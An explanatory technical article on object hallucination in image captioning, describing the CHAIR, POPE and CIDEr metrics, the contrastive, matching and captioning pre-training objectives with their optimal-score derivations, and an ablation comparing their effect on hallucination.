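# How contrastive, matching and captioning objectives in vision-language pre-training affect hallucination

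## Hallucination in image descriptions and how it is measured

Image captioning models are neural networks that learn to describe pictures from large collections of images paired with text. They sometimes write fluent sentences that mention things not in the picture, a persistent fault called hallucination. One suspected influence is pre-training, the first and largest stage of learning, which usually combines up to three objectives. The contrastive objective trains a model to tell true image-text pairs from mismatched ones by similarity, the matching objective to classify a pair as matched or not, and the captioning objective to predict the words of a caption from the image. Finding out whether one objective leads to more hallucination than another requires counting hallucinations, so the counting method matters.

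### How a captioning model works

A captioning model has two main parts, a vision encoder and a text decoder. The vision encoder turns the image into vectors (lists of numbers), often one for each small square patch of the image. The text decoder then writes the caption one word at a time. At each step, it uses the image vectors and the words so far to give each word in its vocabulary a probability, then adds a likely one. In *Plausible May Not Be Faithful*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2022) built a model of this kind from two existing networks. The vision encoder came from CLIP, which had been trained on 400 million image-text pairs, and the text decoder was BERT, a language model that they restricted to working from left to right.

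The model is first pre-trained on millions of image-text pairs, mostly from the web, where the text may describe the image well, badly or hardly at all. It is then fine-tuned on a much smaller set of captions that people wrote for the purpose.

Since about 2023, most work has moved to large vision-language models (LVLMs), which replace the decoder with a large language model. Li, Du and colleagues (2023) describe the usual training process in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*. Developers first train a vision encoder and a language model separately. They then connect the two through a small alignment network and train on image-text pairs until the language model can caption an image. Finally, they fine-tune the model on instructions, which are questions and requests about images paired with good answers.

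### Hallucination and grounding

A hallucination is generated text that the image does not support. Object hallucination, the most studied kind, is the naming of an object that is not in the image. In an example from *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018), a captioning model describes a woman on the phone as "talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", but there is no bench in the photograph. Readers could not detect the error from the caption alone, because people on the phone often do sit on benches.

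Grounding is the dependence of the generated words on what the image shows, while the language prior is how probable a text is without the image. To tell their effects apart, Rohrbach and colleagues trained one model to predict objects from the image alone and another to predict the next word from the preceding words alone. They then checked which model's predictions a captioning model's mistakes resembled. One captioning model wrote "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork" about a picture without a fork. For the last word, the language model's top predictions were fork, spoon and bowl, while the image model's were bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table, so the fork came from the language prior. Among several stripped-down versions of one captioning model, those that hallucinated more made errors closer to the language model's predictions. When the researchers followed one model through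 training, its early errors resembled the language model's predictions and its later ones resembled the image model's, which suggests that it learned to write fluently before it learned to use the image.

### Counting hallucinated objects with CHAIR

The standard count comes from the same 2018 paper. CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance) compares the objects in a caption with a list of the objects in the image, and has two versions:

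$$\text{CHAIR-i} = \frac{\text{hallucinated object mentions}}{\text{all object mentions}}$$

$$\text{CHAIR-s} = \frac{\text{captions with at least one hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

Lower is better for both. Take three invented captions:

| Caption | Objects in the image | Objects mentioned | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dog asleep on a sofa | dog, couch | dog, couch | none |
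| A kitchen with a refrigerator, a sink and a microwave | refrigerator, sink | refrigerator, sink, microwave | microwave |
| A man with a surfboard next to a dog and an umbrella | person, surfboard | person, surfboard, dog, umbrella | dog, umbrella |

The captions mention nine objects, of which three are hallucinated, so CHAIR-i is 3/9, or 33%. Two of the three captions contain a hallucination, so CHAIR-s is 2/3, or 67%. If the third caption left out the dog, CHAIR-i would fall to 2/8, or 25%, but CHAIR-s would stay at 67% because it counts a caption with one hallucinated object the same as a caption with two.

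In the table, "sofa" was changed to "couch" and "man" to "person" because CHAIR recognises only a fixed list of object categories, originally 80. The program splits the caption into words, makes each word singular, and looks it up in a list of synonyms. Without this lookup, CHAIR would count "dog" as a hallucination when the human caption said "puppy". A separate rule handles two-word names, so that "hot dog" does not count as a dog.

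The list of objects actually in the image combines annotators' object labels with captions written by people. Rohrbach and colleagues found that using either source alone inflates the hallucination rate, because each misses objects. The labels include "dining table" but not coffee tables or side tables, which people simply call "tables", and the human captions leave out much of what is visible.

### The test images: COCO Caption and NoCaps

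Both sources exist for COCO, a Microsoft collection of everyday photographs from Flickr, and the 80 categories are COCO's own. *Microsoft COCO Captions* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2015) reports that five crowd workers captioned each image. Their instructions were to describe all the important parts of the scene in at least eight words and to leave out unimportant details, which explains why the captions omit some objects. Researchers usually train on about 82,000 of these images and test on 5,000 others, so the test images look much like the training images.

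*nocaps* (Agrawal, Desai and colleagues, 2018) provides ten reference captions for each of 4,500 validation and 10,600 test images from Open Images, a collection larger than COCO with labels for 600 kinds of object. Nearly 400 of those kinds rarely or never appear in COCO's captions. A model trained only on COCO captions can describe dogs and umbrellas but not accordions or dolphins. The benchmark has three subsets: in-domain images contain only COCO's kinds of object, near-domain images mix these with new kinds, and out-of-domain images contain only new kinds.

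To run CHAIR on NoCaps, Dai and colleagues needed a new object list, so they merged the 600 classes into 139 broader categories. A longer list lets CHAIR detect more kinds of hallucinated object, so scores on NoCaps and COCO are not quite comparable. Comparing models on the same images is safer. Lovenia, Dai and colleagues (2024) point out in *Negative Object Presence Evaluation (NOPE) to Measure Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* that such lists vary in granularity between studies.

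### CIDEr, and why a better score can mean a worse caption

For years, though, the number that captioning papers competed on was CIDEr. The score goes back to *CIDEr* (2014), and it measures how closely a caption agrees with the wording that several people chose for the same image. It works on phrases of one to four words. Each phrase $k$ in a caption $c$ gets a weight:

$$g_k(c) = \frac{\text{count of } k \text{ in } c}{\text{count of all phrases of that length in } c} \times \log \frac{\text{number of images}}{\text{number of images with } k \text{ in a human caption}}$$

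The logarithm makes rare phrases valuable and common ones nearly worthless: "a" appears with almost every image and earns close to nothing, while "accordion" earns a lot. For each phrase length $n$, the weights form a vector $g^n(c)$, and the score is the average cosine similarity between that vector and the vectors of the $m$ human captions $s_1, \dots, s_m$:

$$\text{CIDEr}_n(c) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{g^n(c) \cdot g^n(s_j)}{\lVert g^n(c) \rVert \, \lVert g^n(s_j) \rVert}$$

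The final score is the average over the four phrase lengths. CIDEr-D, the version on COCO's evaluation server, also limits the credit for repeating a phrase and penalises captions that are longer or shorter than the human ones. Papers usually report the score multiplied by 100.

This calculation doesn't use the image. A false object lowers the score a little because it adds phrases that the human captions lack, but enough matching phrases elsewhere will make up for it. The caption with the invented bench scored 0.87, while another model's true caption, "A woman is talking on a cell phone", scored 0.54. When Rohrbach and colleagues compared scores caption by caption, they found a weak correlation between CIDEr and the absence of hallucination (0.19 to 0.26 for three models). Adding CHAIR to CIDEr raised the correlation with human ratings of the captions from 0.28 to 0.32, so CHAIR measures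 something that people care about and CIDEr misses.

Human captions' CIDEr scores also suggest that the metric measures agreement more than accuracy. Chen and colleagues scored a new human caption for each test image against captions by five other people, and the human captions got 0.854, or about 85 on the scale that papers use. Captioning models passed that score long ago because their wording is closer to the average caption, not because they describe images more accurately than people do.

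Things get worse when CIDEr becomes the goal of training. In self-critical sequence training, a second round of fine-tuning, the model samples captions, receives their CIDEr scores as rewards, and shifts towards whatever scored well. Rohrbach and colleagues saw this raise hallucination in several of the small models of 2018, though not in all. Dai and colleagues repeated the test on released models with large-scale pre-training, running each one on COCO and on the out-of-domain part of the NoCaps validation set. Some of their results:

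| Model | Trained on CIDEr | COCO: CIDEr | COCO: CHAIR-s (%) | NoCaps: CIDEr | NoCaps: CHAIR-s (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VinVL Base | no | 129.3 | 10.0 | 83.1 | 21.2 |
| VinVL Base | yes | 140.4 | 10.9 | 87.5 | 32.1 |
| OFA Large | no | 140.5 | 8.9 | 103.2 | 10.2 |
| OFA Large | yes | 149.5 | 8.1 | 113.1 | 12.4 |
| BLIP Large | no | 136.7 | 8.8 | 115.3 | 10.5 |

For VinVL Base, CIDEr training raised both CIDEr and hallucination on both sets of images. On COCO, CHAIR-s rose from 10.0 to 10.9, or about 45 more hallucinated captions in 5,000. A change that small from a single training run is weak evidence by itself. On the out-of-domain images, CHAIR-s rose from 21.2 to 32.1, so nearly a third of the captions named something absent from the image. After CIDEr training, OFA Large hallucinated slightly less on COCO but more on the out-of-domain images.

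The captions show the kinds of error that occur. Before CIDEr training, VinVL Base correctly described a green garbage can "with a face painted on it". After training, it described the face as a picture of a dog. OFA Large, shown a chest of drawers, described a mirror on top that wasn't there. Dai and colleagues suspect that the training pushes models to include details that resemble those in human captions, whether or not they are in the image, and that the risk grows when a model is uncertain about the image's content. This explanation is speculative, but it fits the pattern in the table.

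The survey cannot show why the three models differ, because they vary in architecture and amount of pre-training data (6.5 million image-text pairs for VinVL, 129 million for BLIP) as well as in objectives. Separating the effects of these factors requires a controlled experiment, which Dai and colleagues also ran.

### POPE: asking instead of parsing

CHAIR suited models that wrote ten-word captions. The length of an LVLM's description depends on the prompt, and Li and colleagues showed that this can change the score greatly. They asked five LVLMs to "Generate a short caption of the image" and then to "Provide a brief description of the given image", which mean nearly the same thing. LLaVA's average response grew from 64 words to 91, and its CHAIR-s rose from 32.7% to 62.7%. mPLUG-Owl's CHAIR-s tripled, from 25.4% to 76.8%. InstructBLIP wrote about eight words for either prompt, and its CHAIR-s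 stayed below 4%.

Their alternative was POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), which skips the caption and asks the model directly: "Is there a chair in the image?" The answer is yes or no, so there is nothing to parse. The common version uses 500 COCO images with six questions each. Three questions concern objects that are present and three concern absent ones, and the absent ones come from one of three procedures:

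- **Random**: any absent objects. For a picture of a kitchen, perhaps a giraffe.
- **Popular**: the absent objects that are most frequent in the whole collection, such as a person.
- **Adversarial**: the absent objects that most often appear together with what is in the picture, such as an oven.

The popular and adversarial questions ask about the kinds of objects that LVLMs are known to hallucinate. Li and colleagues found that roughly half of the hallucinated objects in captions from four LVLMs were among the ten most frequent objects in COCO. They also found that in images with a dining table, more than half of the hallucinated objects were among the ten that most often appear with one.

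Half the correct answers are "no", so a model that always answers "yes" gets 50% accuracy. Early LVLMs were close to this. LLaVA answered "yes" to 95% of the random questions and scored 54%. Many papers quote the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall on the "yes" answers), which is more lenient because always answering "yes" gives 67%.

Newer models score so high on POPE that errors in its answer key seriously affect the results, and small differences between high scores mean very little. Neuhaus and Hein (2025) checked the labels by hand in *RePOPE*. Of the "yes" labels, 9.3% were wrong and another 13.8% had no clear answer; for instance, a scooter was counted as a motorcycle. Of the "no" labels, 1.7% were wrong and 4.3% were unclear. Correcting the labels changed the ranking of 17 models considerably, and InternVL2.5-26B dropped from first place to tenth. In *SpecLook* (2026),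 the method answered some POPE questions after a single look at the image, and 234 of those answers were marked wrong under the original labels. With the corrected labels, 137 of them were right, 41 were removed as ambiguous, and 56 were still wrong.

POPE also tests a different skill from captioning. A model may correctly answer that an image contains no bench and still mention a bench when describing the image, when it hasn't been asked to check for one.

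### What these scores miss

CHAIR and POPE both test only for the presence of objects. A caption can get an object's color, number or position wrong, or misread a sign, and still get a perfect CHAIR score. CHAIR also misses invented objects that are not on its object list. OpenCHAIR, one of the tests in *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (2025), addresses this limitation by using a language model to match objects by meaning instead of a fixed table of synonyms.

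The advantage of short captions is harder to remove. Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026), in *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, measured it by having LLaVA-1.5-7B describe the same 400 images and changing only the maximum length. When the average length rose from 49.5 to 84.2 words, the share of descriptions containing a hallucinated object rose from 28% to 51%. Their method for reducing hallucination lowered CHAIR-s from 37% to 23%, but it also halved the length of the descriptions and reduced the share of real objects mentioned from 0.78 to 0.70. They admit that part of the gain comes from saying less. A CHAIR score is hard to interpret without length and object recall, so recent papers such as *ReWEIGH the Evidence* (2026) report all three.

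CIDEr is not useful for evaluating long descriptions because its length penalty is too steep. A caption 18 words longer than a human reference keeps about 1% of the score it would otherwise get against that reference. *The Devil is in the EOS* (2025) found CIDEr highly unreliable for detailed captions.

*HalDec-Bench* (Saito, Shinoda and colleagues, 2026) covers more types of error than CHAIR. People checked about 104,000 sentences, most of them from image descriptions by a range of models, and sorted the errors into types that include object, attribute, number, location and relation. For many models, the most common errors were wrong attributes, such as colour or texture, which CHAIR does not measure. OpenAI's GPT-5, since superseded, hallucinated in 6.5% of its sentences, and ShareGPT, an earlier captioner, in 26.6%. If errors occurred independently, a ten-sentence description at the 6.5%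 rate would contain at least one about half the time.

*CAPEval* (Liu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) addresses the length problem by scoring coverage and precision separately. Each of its 300 images has a long human description, broken into a checklist of single facts. A language model marks each fact as right, wrong or not mentioned in the caption under test. Coverage is the share of facts the caption mentions, rightly or wrongly, and precision is the share of those mentions that are right, so leaving out uncertain details doesn't raise coverage. However, precision doesn't fall when a caption invents something the checklist doesn't cover, such as a giraffe in a street scene. DCScore, the metric in *Painting with Words* (2025), splits the generated caption itself into its smallest pieces of information and computes precision over those, so the giraffe counts as an error.

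## What the three objectives reward

The contrastive, matching and captioning objectives all use the same data, images paired with their accompanying text, but each sets a different task. The task determines which parts of the model learn and what the scores mean. For a perfect learner, the three scores would differ mainly by one term, the language prior, which also produced the fork in the caption about a plate of broccoli.

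### The contrastive objective

CLIP, the OpenAI model whose vision encoder Dai and colleagues reused, made this objective standard for images and text. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained two encoders, one that reads only the image and one that reads only the text. Each produces a single vector, which a final layer maps into a common space and scales to length 1. The similarity $s(x,t)$ of an image $x$ and a text $t$ is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, a number from −1 to 1.

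A batch of $N$ pairs gives $N^2$ similarities, of which only $N$ belong to true pairs. Training raises those and lowers the rest:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ITC}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s(x_k,t_k)/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s(x_k,t_j)/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s(x_k,t_k)/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s(x_j,t_k)/\tau}}\right]$$

Each fraction is a softmax, which turns a list of scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The left fraction compares the $N$ texts for a fixed image, and the right fraction compares the $N$ images for a fixed text. The loss is low when the true partner gets most of the probability in both directions.

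The temperature $\tau$ controls how much a small difference in similarity affects the probabilities. Suppose an image has similarities of 0.30 with its true text and 0.20 and 0.10 with two others. At $\tau = 0.07$, where CLIP's training started, the true text gets a probability of 0.77. At $\tau = 0.01$, the lowest value that Radford and colleagues allowed, it gets more than 0.9999. Some scaling is necessary because CLIP's batches held 32,768 pairs. Without it ($\tau = 1$), even a similarity of 1 for the true text and −1 for every other text would give the true text a probability of about 0.0002.

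CLIP learns the temperature along with the weights of both encoders. It has no text decoder, so it can score a text but cannot write one.

Radford and colleagues trace CLIP's contrastive loss to a 2016 method for learning similarities, a 2018 loss called InfoNCE, and work on medical images. They had first tried to predict captions. Their language model used twice the computing power of its image encoder, but it learned to recognise the categories of ImageNet, a standard classification test, three times more slowly than a simpler model that predicted which words a text contains and ignored their order. Switching the simpler model to the contrastive objective made it another four times more efficient. They argue that the text accompanying an image varies so much that its exact words are hard to predict, and that picking out the right text as a whole is easier.

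### The matching objective

A contrastive model compares two finished summaries, one of the image and one of the text. Matching combines the two inputs in more detail before it judges them. Li, Selvaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Align before Fuse*, describe a model called ALBEF, in which a third network takes in the vectors of all the image patches and all the words. It combines them through cross-attention, a mechanism by which each word's vector draws on the image patches most relevant to it. A final layer turns the result into $m(x,t)$, the probability that the image and the text belong together. With $y=1$ for a true pair and $y=0$ for a mismatched one, the loss for a pair is the binary cross-entropy:

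$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ITM}} = -\big[\,y\log m(x,t) + (1-y)\log\big(1-m(x,t)\big)\big]$$

If the model gives a pair a 0.9 probability of matching, the loss is 0.11 when the pair is true and 2.3 when it is mismatched. The loss trains the joint network and, through it, the two encoders that supply its input.

Earlier models such as UNITER and LXMERT already used matching, but they relied on a separate object detector to process the image. ALBEF dropped the detector and added a contrastive loss to make the image and text vectors comparable before the joint network combined them. Li and colleagues also used the contrastive similarities to choose hard negatives, which are mismatched texts and images that closely resemble the true ones. ALBEF's third loss hid 15% of the words in a text and trained the model to fill them in from the image and the remaining words. This is not a captioning objective,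 because the model did not have to write a sentence from the beginning.

### The captioning objective

The captioning objective trains the text decoder to give the true next word a high probability at each step. For a text with words $w_1, \dots, w_K$, the loss is:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ICLM}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p(w_k \mid w_1,\dots,w_{k-1},x)$$

A word to which the model assigns a probability of 50% adds 0.69 to the loss, and a word at 1% adds 4.6. The log-probabilities of successive words add up to the log-probability of the whole text, so a low loss means that the model assigns the true text a high probability for that image. During training, the preceding words always come from the true text, and the model can compute all $K$ terms at once. When it generates a caption, it has to predict each word from the words it has already generated.

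The loss trains the decoder and, through it, the vision encoder. Captioning models had used it for years before Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *BLIP*, combined it with the other two. For each pair, BLIP runs the image through the vision encoder once and the text through a text network three times, in a different mode for each loss:

| Objective | What the text network receives | What it computes | Parts that learn |
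|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | the text alone | a vector to compare with the image's vector | vision encoder, text encoder |
| Matching | the whole text and the image | the probability that they belong together | vision encoder, text encoder with cross-attention, matching layer |
| Captioning | the preceding words and the image | a probability for each possible next word | vision encoder, text decoder with cross-attention |

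BLIP's text encoder and text decoder share all their weights except those of the self-attention layers, which combine information from different words. Those layers have to differ because the encoder uses the words on both sides of a position, while the decoder uses only the preceding ones. The cross-attention layers, which bring in the image, are shared, so they learn from both matching and captioning. Matching can therefore change how the decoder uses an image, even though it doesn't train the decoder to generate text. Li and colleagues compared several sharing schemes and found that this one did not harm the captions, with a CIDEr score of 127.8 compared with 127.4 for entirely separate weights.

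### What a perfect learner ends up with

Bayes' rule gives the optimal score for each objective if the model has unlimited data and capacity and reaches the lowest possible loss, and if the mismatched texts are drawn at random from the training set.

For the contrastive loss, the proof comes from van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, the paper that introduced InfoNCE. Take an image $x$ and $N$ texts in random order. One of them came with the image, so it is a draw from $p(t \mid x)$, the distribution of texts for that image. The others are draws from $p(t)$, the distribution of texts over the whole training set. The probability that text $k$ is the true one is:

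$$P(k) = \frac{p(t_k \mid x)\prod_{l\neq k}p(t_l)}{\sum_{j}p(t_j \mid x)\prod_{l\neq j}p(t_l)} = \frac{p(t_k \mid x)/p(t_k)}{\sum_{j}p(t_j \mid x)/p(t_j)}$$

The second form follows from dividing the numerator and the denominator by the product of all the $p(t_l)$. The loss is lowest when the model's softmax equals this probability, which requires $e^{s/\tau}$ to be proportional to the ratio $p(t \mid x)/p(t)$. Taking logarithms gives:

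$$\frac{s(x,t)}{\tau} = \log\frac{p(t \mid x)}{p(t)} + b(x)$$

The ratio is how many times more often a text occurs with this image than it does overall. Its logarithm, the pointwise mutual information, is positive when the image makes the text more likely, zero when the image makes no difference and negative when it makes the text less likely. The leftover term $b(x)$ can vary between images but is the same for every text, so it doesn't affect which text ranks first. The result doesn't depend on the number of mismatched texts. CLIP's loss also runs from text to images. In *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric*, Uesaka, Suzuki and colleagues (2024) point out that at the optimum for both directions together, the leftover term is a single constant.

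*OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for vision-language models, multiplies both sides of the same result by $\tau$ to get the raw similarity. At $\tau = 0.01$, a text whose ratio is five times another's has a similarity only 0.016 higher, so a small difference in cosine similarity can be strong evidence. The unknown constant is a bigger problem. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) explains that InfoNCE determines the ratio only up to a constant factor, so a contrastive score can rank texts for an image but doesn't show by itself whether the image supports even the best of them.

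Matching gives the ratio on an absolute scale. If a share $\pi$ of the training pairs are true, Bayes' rule gives the odds that a particular pair is true:

$$\frac{m(x,t)}{1-m(x,t)} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{p(t \mid x)}{p(t)}$$

Solving for $m$ gives the logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$:

$$m(x,t) = \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p(t \mid x)}{p(t)}+\log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\right)$$

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) derives this optimum alongside the contrastive one. With equal numbers of true and mismatched pairs, a ratio of 1 gives a matching probability of 0.5 and a ratio of 5 gives 0.83. Developers choose $\pi$, so they can calculate the ratio from the probability. Hard negatives change the optimum because they are not drawn at random from $p(t)$.

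Captioning involves no mismatched texts. Suppose that, after a certain image and certain opening words, 70% of training texts continue with "dog" and 30% with "puppy". A model that gives these words probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an average loss of 0.61. A model that gives them 0.9 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.76, so overconfidence in the more common word makes the result worse. The loss is lowest when the probabilities equal the frequencies in the data, which means that a perfect captioning model outputs $p(t \mid x)$ itself. One line of algebra then links the objectives:

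$$\log p(t \mid x) = \log\frac{p(t \mid x)}{p(t)} + \log p(t)$$

Apart from a term that is the same for every text, the captioning score is the contrastive score plus the logarithm of $p(t)$, the language prior. The prior equals the average of $p(t \mid x)$ over all images. To estimate it, *IG Captioner* (2023) used a second language model trained only on captions. *Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models* (Lin, Chen et al., 2024) instead gave a captioning model images of random noise and recorded the probability it assigned to each text. As few as one to three noise images worked about as well as thousands of real ones.

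The same equation holds for each word, except that the prior depends on the preceding words. "Fork" is uncommon in captions overall, but much more common after "a plate of food with broccoli and a".

### A mouse or a stapler

Consider a photograph of a keyboard with an unclear object beside it. The caption so far is "a keyboard and a", and the next word will name the object. In the training texts, this opening continues with "mouse" 30% of the time and with "stapler" 1% of the time. The object looks more like a stapler, though: staplers look like this five times as often as mice do. These invented probabilities fit that description:

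| Next word | Language prior | Probability given the image | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| mouse | 0.30 | 0.60 | 2 |
| stapler | 0.01 | 0.10 | 10 |
| any other | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.4 |

A perfect captioning model gives "mouse" six times the probability of "stapler", while the contrastive ratio is five times higher for "stapler". Both scores use the same evidence from the image. They differ only because the captioning score includes the prior, which favours "mouse" by 30 to 1.

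"Mouse" is still the better guess on images like those in the training set, because staplers are too rare there for the evidence in the image to outweigh the prior. Out of 10,000 training images whose text begins this way, 3,000 show a mouse and 100 show a stapler. If 2% of the mice and 10% of the staplers look like the unclear object, that makes 60 mice and 10 staplers. If 30 other objects also look like it, "mouse" is right for 60 of these 100 images and "stapler" for 10.

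For the other 40 images, "mouse" is a hallucination. More training cannot remove it, because the model already has the lowest possible loss. If the model samples words by probability instead of always choosing the most likely one, it does worse and is right at most 46% of the time. The model could avoid the error by writing "a keyboard and a small object", but the captioning objective makes such a phrase only as probable as it is in the training texts, and people who can see what they photographed rarely write that way.

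Things get worse when the test images come from somewhere else. In an office-supplies catalogue, mice and staplers might be equally common. If so, an object that looks like this is five times as likely to be a stapler as a mouse, but a model with the old prior still writes "mouse". Lin and colleagues derive the correction:

$$p_{\text{test}}(t \mid x) \propto p_{\text{train}}(t \mid x)\cdot\frac{p_{\text{test}}(t)}{p_{\text{train}}(t)}$$

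The correction assumes that the two collections differ only in how often mice and staplers appear, not in how they look. If every text is equally likely in the new collection, the corrected score is the pure ratio. In the keyboard example, "stapler" becomes the better answer when mice are less than five times as common as staplers.

ImageNet is a real example, because its test images cover 1,000 categories evenly while web text mentions some of them far more than others. When Lin and colleagues had BLIP choose a category name for each image by its captioning score, it was right 18.6% of the time. Dividing the score by the language prior raised accuracy to 36.2%. *IG Captioner* reports the same problem in a different model, whose probabilities for the category names given an image correlated strongly with their probabilities in text alone. These results don't measure hallucination, because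 the models were choosing labels rather than writing captions, but they show a real model's prior overriding what is in the image.

### Why the prior can't simply go

The pure ratio has the opposite fault of favoring rare words. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the ratio cannot exceed $1/p(t)$, which is 3.3 for "mouse" and 100 for "stapler". If the captioning model gives "mouse" a probability of 0.95 and "stapler" 0.04 for a clear photograph of a mouse, the ratios are 3.2 and 4, so "stapler" ranks higher despite being far less probable. Estimation errors add to the problem. If a word with a prior of 1 in 100,000 mistakenly gets a probability of 1 in 1,000 for some image, its ratio is 100.

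For this reason, Lin and colleagues and *IG Captioner* allow removing only part of the prior. The score becomes $\log p(t \mid x) - \alpha\log p(t)$, with $\alpha$ between 0 (the captioning score) and 1 (the pure ratio). In the keyboard example, "mouse" and "stapler" tie when $\alpha$ is about 0.53. For BLIP on ImageNet, an $\alpha$ of 0.67 gave 40.0% accuracy, higher than with an $\alpha$ of 0 or 1.

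The prior also captures grammar. In another of Lin and colleagues' tests, BLIP had to pick the true caption of a photograph over four scrambled versions of it, such as "white a duck spreads its wings in while the water". Guessing would give 20% accuracy. Using the captioning score, BLIP chose correctly 99.5% of the time. Accuracy was 99.1% with the prior alone, which ignores the photograph, and 44.5% with the pure ratio. Scrambled text is extremely rare with or without a picture of a duck, so its ratio may be as high as that of the proper sentence. A decoder that maximised the ratio would therefore have little to keep its output grammatical.

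### Where real models depart from the theory

According to the derivation, BLIP's matching score and its captioning score divided by the prior should rank texts in the same order, because both depend only on the ratio. Lin and colleagues tested both scores on BLIP's training data by using each to pick an image's text from a random pool. With 100 texts in the pool, accuracy was 96.0% for matching and 94.0% for the divided captioning score. With 5,000 texts, it was 79.8% and 50.9%. Some of the gap may come from the method, since they averaged the log-probabilities over the words of each text and could only estimate the prior. The hard negatives in BLIP's matching loss may also contribute. Even so, a gap of 29 points suggests that the model learned rather different things from the two objectives on the same pairs.

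The undivided captioning score, $p(t \mid x)$, did worst, at 25.1%. It would lose to the ratio even for a perfect learner, because finding the true text in a random pool is exactly the contrastive task. The result therefore doesn't establish Lin and colleagues' conclusion that BLIP overrates common texts even on its training data. The best $\alpha$ for the 5,000 texts is more informative, because it was 0.73 and a perfect learner would need 1. This fits the problem with rare texts, whose ratios are the hardest to estimate.

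Contrastive models have a further limit that more data cannot remove. Uesaka and colleagues show that similarities between vectors of $d$ numbers cannot in general reproduce the true log-ratios for more than $d+1$ distinct pairs. ALBEF's vectors have 256 numbers, and the world contains far more than 257 distinguishable scenes, so the model has to approximate. Which distinctions it loses depends on what helped separate the texts in its training batches. Matching does not have this particular limit because a joint network computes its score, rather than a comparison of two vectors.

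BLIP's captioning loss also differs slightly from the formula because it uses label smoothing, which spreads 10% of the target probability evenly across the vocabulary. In the keyboard example, this lowers the best probability for "mouse" from 0.60 to about 0.54 and for "stapler" from 0.10 to about 0.09, so the odds hardly change. The training texts matter much more. The BLIP paper includes a web image of birds over a lake at sunset that came with the text "from bridge near my house". A model that learned perfectly would reproduce such texts as faithfully as accurate ones.

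Only captioning trains a decoder to generate text. The other two objectives can affect that text only through the parts they share with the decoder, which are the vision encoder and, in a model like BLIP, much of the text network. A good contrastive encoder could still help. Uesaka and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, an encoder with the optimal contrastive score contains nearly everything needed to classify an image. For each category, their classifier takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the image vector and adds the log of the category's prior probability. A decoder can combine evidence and prior in a similar way, but if the image vectors don't distinguish a mouse from a stapler, its choice between them depends on the prior. Contrastive and matching losses would reduce hallucination if they improved such distinctions, but when Dai and colleagues added them to a captioning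 model, hallucination changed little.

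## The three objectives compared in one captioning model

Dai and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that changes one part of a system at a time, to find out which objectives affect hallucination. They gave copies of the same captioning model different kinds of further pre-training, then counted the hallucinated objects in each copy's captions. They released the results in 2022 and published them in May 2023 at EACL, a computational linguistics conference.

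### How the experiment worked

The model combined a ViT-L/14 vision encoder, a version of CLIP's encoder that cuts the image into patches 14 pixels wide, with a BERT decoder of 110 million parameters. Dai and colleagues chose this encoder after testing eight with the same decoder. Across the eight, the share of captions with a hallucinated object ranged from 11.6% to 19.1% on COCO and from 33.5% to 49.9% on the out-of-domain images of NoCaps, and ViT-L/14 had the lowest share on both.

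Each copy of the model then went through these stages:

1. **Further pre-training** on CC3M, a collection of 3 million images with text from the web, using one objective or a combination. The baseline copy skipped this stage.
2. **Fine-tuning** on COCO's training images and their human captions, for ten passes through the data. Every copy did this, so every copy learned to write captions.
3. **Testing** with CHAIR on COCO's test images and on the out-of-domain part of the NoCaps validation set.

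One copy of the model had the ordinary contrastive loss. Another had a word-patch version, which compares individual words with individual patches instead of the whole text with the whole image. Two more combined the word-patch loss with matching, one using mismatched pairs drawn at random from the batch and the other using hard negatives. The last copy had the captioning loss, which is also used in fine-tuning.

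The settings were nearly the same throughout. Batches held 512 image-text pairs for captioning and 1,024 for the contrastive and matching losses, which tend to work better with more mismatched pairs.

### The results

| Further pre-training on CC3M | COCO: CIDEr | COCO: CHAIR-s (%) | NoCaps: CIDEr | NoCaps: CHAIR-s (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 120.7 | 11.6 | 59.8 | 33.5 |
| contrastive | 120.5 | 11.7 | 59.9 | 33.8 |
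| word-patch contrastive | 121.2 | 11.3 | 60.5 | 32.9 |
| word-patch contrastive and matching | 121.0 | 11.5 | 60.2 | 33.1 |
| word-patch contrastive and hard-negative matching | 120.9 | 11.7 | 59.9 | 33.3 |
| captioning | 122.3 | 10.9 | 92.1 | 14.5 |

On COCO, none of the objectives changed the number of hallucinated captions much. The baseline hallucinated in about 580 of its 5,000 captions, the contrastive copy in 585 and the word-patch copy in 565. Adding matching to the word-patch loss raised the count by about 10 captions with random mismatches and by about 20 with hard negatives. Captioning gave the lowest count, 545.

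The objectives differ much more clearly on out-of-domain images. Every copy with contrastive or matching training still hallucinated in about a third of its captions, while the copy with captioning training did so in about a seventh. CHAIR-i was 24.2% for the baseline, between 23.8% and 24.4% for the contrastive and matching copies, and 8.3% for the captioning copy.

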